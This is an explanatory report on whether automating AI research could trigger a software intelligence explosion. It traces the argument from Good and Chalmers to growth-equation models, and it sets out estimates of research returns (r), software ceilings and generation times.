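# The conditions for an intelligence explosion: room for better software, returns to research, and the time each round takes

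## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does it depend on?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

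Good's machine was hypothetical. Researchers today discuss a more specific loop, parts of which already run inside the companies that build AI. AI systems write code, run experiments and test ideas. When this work improves a company's software, the chips it already owns can run more AI researchers than before, or more capable ones, and these carry out the next round of research. People still direct most of this work. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. These figures appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some twenty researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

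AI could also help to design better chips or build more of them. Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this subject, treats these as separate loops with longer delays in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Producing a stock of new chips takes many months and building a new chip factory takes years, while software improvements don't involve these delays. An explosion driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. Most recent models describe this case.

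### The basic terms

Software here means every source of AI progress other than more computing hardware. It covers algorithms, training data, training methods, and the tools that let a model search the web or work through a long task. Some improvements let a system do the same thing with less computation. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a constant level of performance fell to one eighteenth, according to OpenAI figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The same chips could therefore run eighteen times as many copies. Other improvements let a system do something its predecessors could not. These may well matter more, but they are much harder to measure, so most of the numbers in this field measure efficiency.

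Effective compute is the amount of physical computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. A company that runs 1,000 chips with software twice as efficient as last year's has as much effective compute as it would with 2,000 of the same chips and last year's software.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so a thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training effort needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a little under three orders of magnitude, or about nine and a half doublings.

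Doubling time is how long one of those doublings takes. Nine and a half doublings in seven years is roughly one every nine months. Other estimates are shorter. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for training efficiency, and Forethought settled on about six months after weighing an estimate for training models against one for running them. The estimates differ partly because each measure leaves out different things. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account than the GPT-2 figure would include what models can do in practice. Over a year, software becomes about six times better with a doubling every 4.5 months, but about 4,000 times better with a doubling every month.

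Full automation is the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. An AI system that handles nine out of ten research tasks falls short, because a person still has to do the tenth. AI could reach full automation before companies replace their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, because of regulation or slow adoption, a company might keep its researchers long after AI could replace them at equal cost.

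Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers full automation would supply by dividing the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that one company's chips can generate in a day by the number that a day of research seems to take. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million automated researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If the software became twice as efficient, the same chips would run 40 million automated ones.

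That estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computation to run as present systems do, but at first it might need far more. Forethought warns that if an early system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed, so a high initial requirement would affect the starting date more than the eventual size of the workforce.

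### Three conditions

A workforce of millions would very probably speed up research, but research might not keep speeding up, and the gains might not be large or come within months. That depends on the returns to research, how much room there is for better software, and how long each round of improvement takes.

Returns to research determine whether progress accelerates. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but better software supplies more AI researchers, and progress accelerates only if the second effect is stronger. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers need four and a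 half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers instead, the two researchers finish in six weeks, compared with two months for the first doubling. Each later doubling is faster still if the pattern holds.

Under full automation, software progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, as long as each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Researchers measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

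A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good its software, and this software ceiling limits how far progress can go. Forethought roughly estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) beyond the first AI systems to match top human experts. In one of the scenarios it finds fairly plausible, however, a software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude (a thousandfold). The ceiling also affects speed somewhat, because an accelerating process with more room has longer to accelerate.

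Generation time limits how fast progress can go. It is the length of one round, from an AI system starting research to its improved successor starting research. Training a new leading model currently takes about three months, although developers can fine-tune an existing model much faster. Part of each round is deployment lag, the time between finding an improvement and using it in research. If better AI could not shorten that lag, it would set a minimum length for each round.

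Much of the argument in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) relies on distinguishing two easily confused quantities: generation time, which is the length of a round, and doubling time, which is how long software takes to become twice as good. If a three-month round makes software four times better, the doubling time is six weeks, but nobody can use the gain in the next round of research until the full three months are over.

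Strength on one condition does not necessarily make up for failure on another, as a savings account can illustrate. How the payout changes as the balance grows represents returns to research, a cap on the balance represents the ceiling, and the time between payouts represents generation time. Suppose the account opens with $100, doubles every month and is capped at $100 million. After ten months it holds $102,400, which is about 1,000 times the opening balance and still far below the cap.

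Changing any one of these terms can slow or stop the growth. If the cap is $400, the account is full after two months, and a higher interest rate only fills it sooner. If the bank makes a payout once every five years, the saver still has $100 at the end of the fourth year, whatever the rate or the cap. A thousandfold payout in year five would make up for the wait in the long run, but it wouldn't help anyone who needed the money within a year. And if the bank pays a flat $100 a month, whatever the balance, the doublings take one month, then two, then four, and a thousandfold gain takes 83 years even with no cap.

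### Three things that writers call an explosion

Some disagreements about whether an intelligence explosion is likely come from people using the word for different things.

The mildest is a one-off speed-up. AI takes over the research, the workforce suddenly grows and progress becomes several times faster, but diminishing returns then slow it down again. The gains could still be dramatic. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, too low for continued acceleration, and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year, then improves much less in later years.

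A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a state in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues work through what this might look like, using averages from three fields of AI research that give an r of about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data and assumes that r stays constant, so it is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

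Singular growth is stronger still. In the mathematical model, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The toy model with easier discoveries behaves this way. Its doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to only eight months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. Such a model can be useful even to people who don't believe growth would become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would, and thinks the usual view is that the model would stop matching reality at some point before the critical date, perhaps after describing a very large gain quite well.

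Growth can also be faster than any exponential without being singular. If the savings account paid out once a year and multiplied the balance by 10, then by 100, then by 10,000, and so on, it would eventually overtake every account with a fixed interest rate, but it would still hold a finite sum on any given date. For the balance to reach infinity in finite time, the intervals between payouts would have to shrink towards zero, and Ord proves that no increase in the size of the payouts can substitute for this. Doubt that research rounds could become arbitrarily short is therefore a good reason to doubt singular growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI progress could become extremely fast.

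From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it: an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition does not require infinite growth, so a process that stops at a ceiling can qualify if it makes enough progress first. An acceleration that sustains itself but stays slow does not qualify.

The one-off speed-up is harder to classify. In the example where r is 0.7, five doublings take about ten months, rather than the two and a half years they would take at one doubling every six months. Read literally, the definition makes this look like a borderline case. Chan and colleagues would presumably exclude it, because they hold that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. But they also concede that a precise test for an intelligence explosion is tricky to write, and they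 leave that to future work.

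## How did a simple argument become a list of conditions?

Good's argument has one explicit step, from a machine that outdoes people to a machine that designs better machines. For an explosion to follow, each machine must also improve on the last by enough, the improvements must keep coming, somebody must want to build the successors, and the rounds must be short. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the work since then has gone into finding the assumptions behind that claim.

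### The premise about proportionate gains

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) split the argument into three premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one was false. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that this will lead in turn to superintelligence, which he defined as AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two.

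Good's reasoning supports the last step. Suppose the first AI system to surpass every human exceeds its creators' intelligence by a certain ratio. If that system and each of its successors can build another that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. But this works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and thought it was the most promising target for opponents.

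If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Chalmers also considered a series in which the gains halve, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent. Every system in that series is still more intelligent than its maker, as in Good's argument, but there is no explosion.

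In a symposium on the paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had stipulated a minimum gain for every generation. This answers the formal objection, but Chalmers acknowledged that a critic can still ask why the gains should stay above the minimum.

His own evidence that they would was thin. He pointed out that Alan Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small.

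Chalmers noticed a further difficulty that recurs in every later version of the debate. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Growth from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 on one scale is growth from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, so the same history can look explosive or steady. He showed that the argument doesn't have to be about intelligence. It can use any ability, such as programming, as long as having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have still more of it. Other abilities would then explode only if they rose along with that one.

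Even systems that could build better successors might not do so. Chalmers called the possible reasons "defeaters" and sorted them into two groups. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters are decisions by people or AI systems not to build a successor, or to stop others from building one. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, and measuring the productivity of AI research could not rule them out.

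The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. Forty-nine generations could take a year or a millennium. To argue that the process would be quick, Chalmers separately assumed that the systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### Which limit would bind first?

Around the same time, the futurist Anders Sandberg attended a workshop on intelligence explosions and was struck by how confident some participants were about how fast one would happen. He asked an email list what the main limiting factor would be and suggested seven: economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and signal delays due to the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel responded to each. They defined an explosion as a rise from human level to between 100 and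 1,000 times that level, and were willing to count one that took a century.

They dismissed the two economic limits quickly, arguing that once a human-level system existed, governments and companies would compete to fund it whatever the economic growth rate. Experiments were harder to dismiss, because some physical processes may be slow however clever the experimenter is. They conceded that nobody could settle this in advance, but argued that research today is limited by a shortage of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were also already running as fast as possible.

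It need not be much of a coincidence if a laboratory seems short of both staff and equipment. A well-run laboratory divides its budget so that another dollar on either would buy the same progress. If the supply of researchers grew a thousandfold and the equipment did not, experiments could become the main constraint even if they had never looked like one before.

Their answers to the remaining limits rely heavily on faster hardware:

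- If its software proved too complex to improve, an AI system could leave the software alone and develop faster chips.
- If the first system needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at the start, but hardware costs would fall and the explosion would begin later.
- Bandwidth between systems would matter little because research divides into separate problems. Bandwidth inside a system might limit the depth of its thought, but there would be room to raise its clock speed first.
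- Signals in the brain travel so slowly that moving the same design to silicon and copper could make it 1,000 times faster before the speed of light became a problem.

None of this helps much with a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. Present AI systems also run on silicon already, so any gain from that change is already part of their starting point. Loosemore and Goertzel made a reasonable case that no item on the list would permanently prevent a thousandfold gain from hardware and software together, but they said much less about how long it would take. They treated a first doubling in five years and one in two months as fairly minor variations on one process. Under the definition used here, that difference could determine whether an explosion occurs.

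### Returns and recalcitrance

A list of possible obstacles does not show whether the gains outweigh them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about investment, asking how much more thinking an AI system gets back when it uses its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He used the first nuclear reactor as an illustration but warned that he did not mean the comparison as an argument.

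An intelligence explosion depends on both the size of the returns to research and the time they take to arrive. A nuclear reactor shows how these differ. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k, and the reaction sustains itself when k is at least 1. In the 1942 reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

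Yudkowsky described three cases for AI:

- **Below 1.** Each gain costs far more than the last. If the return on work is only its logarithm (to base 10, say), 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and reinvesting that gain raises it to about 3.001. The process fizzles out.
- **Slightly above 1.** AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work.
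- **Well above 1, with quick returns.** An AI system improves its own software or gains access to more computers, and can do so repeatedly without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He then found no common pattern in the historical evidence. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. But Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power, so better software had contributed a great deal. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but the power of its chips grew faster than the spending. Picking the case that looks most like AI would not settle the question. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed return curve, so that past observations could rule out some of the curves.

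Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied a simple formula, which Thorstad reproduces:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much design effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, the growth rate doubles each time too, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

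The argument then depends on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom supported the version in which it falls by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the capacity of a chip took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance rose.

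He is right about the effort, but his conclusion depends on the unit. Chip capacity doubled every two years, so it grew about three-million-fold over the period, and a doubling in 2014 added far more capacity than a doubling in 1971. Recalcitrance therefore fell steeply per unit of capacity, and rose only if each doubling counts as one unit. The second measure is close to how Thorstad thinks intelligence behaves. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Bostrom's formula cannot settle which unit to use, so Chalmers's difficulty about scales remains.

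### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that growth in intelligence will keep accelerating until AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even rapid exponential growth is slow by that standard, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

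Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. Growth of this kind is so unusual that he assigns it a low probability at the outset and wants strong evidence for it, beyond a demonstration that it is possible. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated accelerating population growth and projected that world population would become infinite in 2026. Loosemore and Goertzel had put the burden on skeptics, asking for a good reason to think an explosion would fail. Thorstad's demand seems fair for a claim about many orders of magnitude, but it is a weaker objection to a claim that progress will be several times faster for a year or two. He has also softened his wording since his 2022 working paper, which called the growth assumptions "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which leaves more room for new evidence to count.

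His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI does not remove the problem, because easy discoveries run out whether humans or AI make them.

Later models accept all of this and still allow acceleration under full automation, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. In semiconductors, which Thorstad offers as a prime example of declining productivity, the research needed per doubling rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, or only about 14 percent each time. That decline is far too mild to stop a loop in which every doubling of capacity also doubles the research workforce. Thorstad rightly warns that even a small decline becomes large when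 compounded over many cycles, but in such a loop the workforce compounds too. Better chips did not double the number of chip researchers in this way, and software may become harder to improve at a different rate, but diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress accelerates.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Many people would call a tenfold speed-up explosive, but the process could not accelerate beyond that. Testing this objection requires a model that also includes computing power or unautomated tasks as inputs, because a model with research labour as its only input contains nothing else that could run short.

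His fourth reason, physical limits, applies mostly to hardware. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits risk overheating, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. A software explosion on existing chips would avoid these problems, although it would eventually reach the limit of how good software can get. Thorstad suspects that long-studied algorithms may already be close to the best possible. The chess programs are a small piece of evidence against him, since people had studied computer chess for decades before those gains, but they don't show how much room is left in AI generally.

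The fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Recent models avoid part of this objection by counting copies of an AI researcher, which doesn't require each copy to become more intelligent. The objection still casts doubt on how much the result matters, because a millionfold gain in efficiency might produce only a modest gain in what AI systems can do.

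Two philosophical replies narrow the disagreement. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also offers empirical evidence that strong growth is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Both positions are compatible with most of what Thorstad wrote, because he argued against the strong version.

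### From premises to parameters

Economists already had models of how research effort improves technology and how further improvement gets harder as technology advances. Researchers who applied these models to AI replaced the philosophers' terms with quantities that people can at least try to measure. Software efficiency replaced intelligence, and research effort, supplied by people or by copies of an AI system, replaced optimisation power. Instead of recalcitrance, researchers now estimate how much more research each doubling of software efficiency takes than the last. Yudkowsky's question of whether k exceeds 1 became the question of whether r does. His distinction between early and late neutrons became generation time, and Chalmers's upper limit on intelligence became the software ceiling.

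One of Thorstad's objections to Chalmers applies equally to these estimates. The Turing example was local because it came from one point on a curve that has to hold over a very long range. An r estimated from past AI research is local too. The GPT-2 figures cover a little under three orders of magnitude of software progress, and Forethought roughly estimates that there is room for about twelve more. The data don't guarantee that r will stay the same over that range.

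Still, the two sides can now disagree about something specific. For instance, a sceptic who thinks ideas run out too fast can claim that each doubling of AI software takes two and a half times as much research as the last. Records of past AI research can then provide evidence for or against that claim.

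## When does AI research speed itself up?

The sceptic's claim that ideas run out too fast is about one exponent in a growth equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and it is now the usual starting point for models of a software intelligence explosion.

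### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

Growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

More research labour raises the growth rate. Past progress lowers it, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

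The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β is the difficulty parameter. If β is 1, doubling the software's quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

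When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. The sceptic's factor of two and a half means a β of about 1.32. In Forethought's toy model, β is about 1.58 in the case where progress slows and 0.58 in the case where it accelerates.

### The condition for acceleration

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies more research labour. Suppose that software twice as good always supplies twice as much. Then E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the equation gives

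Growth rate of A = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The only thing on the right that changes is A, and A rises as research goes on. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises too. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same and software improves exponentially. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1.

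Under this equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In the toy model with easier discoveries, β−λ is −0.42, so each doubling takes about 0.75 times as long as the one before.

The derivation depends heavily on E being proportional to A. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, this is straightforward, because the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, a gain produces a more capable system but no extra copies. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

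Measuring software quality in numbers of researchers also deals with part of Chalmers's difficulty about scales, because this loop depends on how much research labour a fixed set of chips can supply. The measure works well for efficiency, but it is much less clear how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

### Working through the 17-month example

Chan and colleagues illustrate a tenfold acceleration with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the last.

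A tenfold pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is about 500 times as good as at the start. If each doubling kept getting shorter in the same way, the model would reach infinity two months later, at about 19 months. Something outside the equation would have to slow the growth very soon after the example ends.

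The example assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the present pace of progress, even though the automated workforce would be far larger than the human one. Forethought roughly estimates that the extra researchers might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. All the times in the calculation are proportional to the first doubling time, so if the first doubling took one month, the tenfold acceleration would come in under four months.

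The value of λ is harder to defend. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made the others more productive. The figures come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β individually, but they hope the ratio r is still reasonably reliable.

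A reliable estimate of r would show whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at about 1.4 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and β at 0.72, but about 44 months with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.36.

An r only slightly above 1 would meet the condition but would not produce much of an explosion. With λ at 1 and r at 1.07, progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 51 doublings, a gain of more than 15 orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is about 12 orders of magnitude away, as Forethought roughly estimates, software would reach it before then.

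### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so the estimates are based on research by people and assume that λ and β would be the same for AI researchers.

The simplest method compares two growth rates. If research labour and software quality have both grown at steady rates for a long time, then E^λ ÷ A^β must have stayed constant. That is possible only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

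r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labour

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by that of the staff of leading AI companies. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which give an r of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep progress from slowing.

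In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider this division suitable for rough calculations. With more data, they prefer to add random variation to the equation and find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. They did this for Stockfish, a chess program updated frequently since 2013. Its ratings give a detailed record of its strength, and each gain of about 99 points counts as one doubling of efficiency. The resulting r is 0.83.

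Most areas of AI have no such record. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each of the three areas they studied, so they used a Bayesian method from the earlier survey. They began with broad assumptions about the exponents and gave more weight to combinations that fitted the data. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or language models.

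The table also includes an estimate from Forethought (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which Tadepalli lists for comparison. This estimate is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so its range is not a statistical interval.

| Source | Data | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI and other algorithms | Growth rates compared, then adjusted by judgement | None given | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed |
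| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program Stockfish | Best fit to a detailed record | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Bayesian, using paper counts | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian, using paper counts | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Bayesian, using paper counts | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
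| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Training efficiency compared with research inputs | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and company staff | Growth rates compared, with simulated uncertainty | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below it. The sceptic's factor of two and a half corresponds to an r of about 0.76, which lies inside every other interval in the table. In Tadepalli's simulations r exceeds 1 in 56 percent of cases, which is not much better than a coin toss. (For an explosion, Tadepalli also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.)

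The seven rows are also not fully independent. Two of them concern computer vision, Ho and Whitfill took their method from Erdil and colleagues, and Tadepalli's figure for staff growth comes partly from Ho and Whitfill. That the rows mostly agree is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among seven separate studies would be. The chess estimate rests on the best record of software progress and is the lowest of the central values, although a chess program is very different from the systems that would automate research.

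Forethought started from similar numbers. It cites Epoch estimates of r of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It also made a very rough calculation for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms improved by a median of 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. But most programmers don't design new algorithms, and Forethought puts little weight on the result.

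### How AI compares with other fields

AI research looks productive compared with the economy as a whole. For the United States between 1948 and 2014, Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32 for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If λ is 1, each doubling of productivity would take more than eight times as much research as the last. If AI took over the research but r stayed at that level, progress would slow sharply after the initial boost.

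Computer chips are at the other extreme, with an r of about 5. Their capacity doubled about 21 times while the research effort behind them rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Forethought cites an earlier estimate that put r at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI and about 7 for computing hardware generally, but warns that both figures may be somewhat too high.

Estimates for AI software mostly fall between these two extremes, so other technologies do not give a typical value to use for AI. The inputs also differ. Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, whereas a software explosion would multiply the labour but not the chips. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes the relevant r lower than one based on total spending.

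Even the estimate for the whole economy is uncertain, because productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their effects are hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain only about as much information on λ and β individually as three independent observations would. Their own fit gave an r of about 0.25, but they could not statistically rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect on productivity.

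That seems unlikely on other grounds, as Erdil and colleagues accept. If one assumes that research raises productivity, the data give a reasonably precise r, but that assumption has to come from outside the data. Erdil and colleagues think the same criticism applies to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, so the chip figure deserves some caution too.

### Growing compute may have inflated the estimates

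Companies' computing power grew quickly during the years the AI estimates cover. The extra chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress that the calculations attribute to researchers may have depended on the chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upward. With a fixed stock of chips, the same number of researchers might find fewer improvements.

Some improvements also save much more computation at large scales than at small ones. Suppose a new method needs computation in proportion to a problem's size, while the old method needed computation in proportion to the square of the size. The new method is 10 times as efficient on a problem of size 10 and 1,000 times as efficient on a problem of size 1,000. Someone measuring progress as problems grew from size 10 to size 1,000 would record another hundredfold gain, even though nobody had discovered anything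 new.

Something like this has happened in AI. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train a model with a lot of computation but relatively small ones when they use little. Part of the transformer's recorded benefit therefore arrived only because companies later trained much larger models.

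Suppose, as a made-up example, that research effort doubles twice while measured efficiency doubles three times, so that r is 1.5. If one of those three doublings came from using existing methods at a larger scale, research at a fixed scale would have produced only two. The r that matters for a software explosion would then be 1, and progress would not accelerate.

Forethought suggests that each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that had been impractical, and that they may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would have to keep searching at a scale others had already explored, so returns could diminish faster than in the past.

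Forethought halves its range for r, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, to allow for fixed hardware. It favours the lower end if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if researchers can get far with better prompts and scaffolding, the software built around a model. The correction could be larger, because in Ho and Whitfill's simplest model of how labour and computing power combine, fixing the number of chips cuts every estimate of r to about a third of its value, below 1 in all cases. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily labour could replace the missing chips.

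### Papers and staff are poor measures of research

Research labour is hard to count, because a paper may take two people a month or a large team several years, and companies don't publish all of their work. A counting error that stays the same in percentage terms doesn't affect the estimate of r, which depends only on growth rates. Someone who misses half the researchers every year, for example, still gets the growth rate right. But the estimate will be wrong if the number of uncounted researchers grows faster or slower than the number counted.

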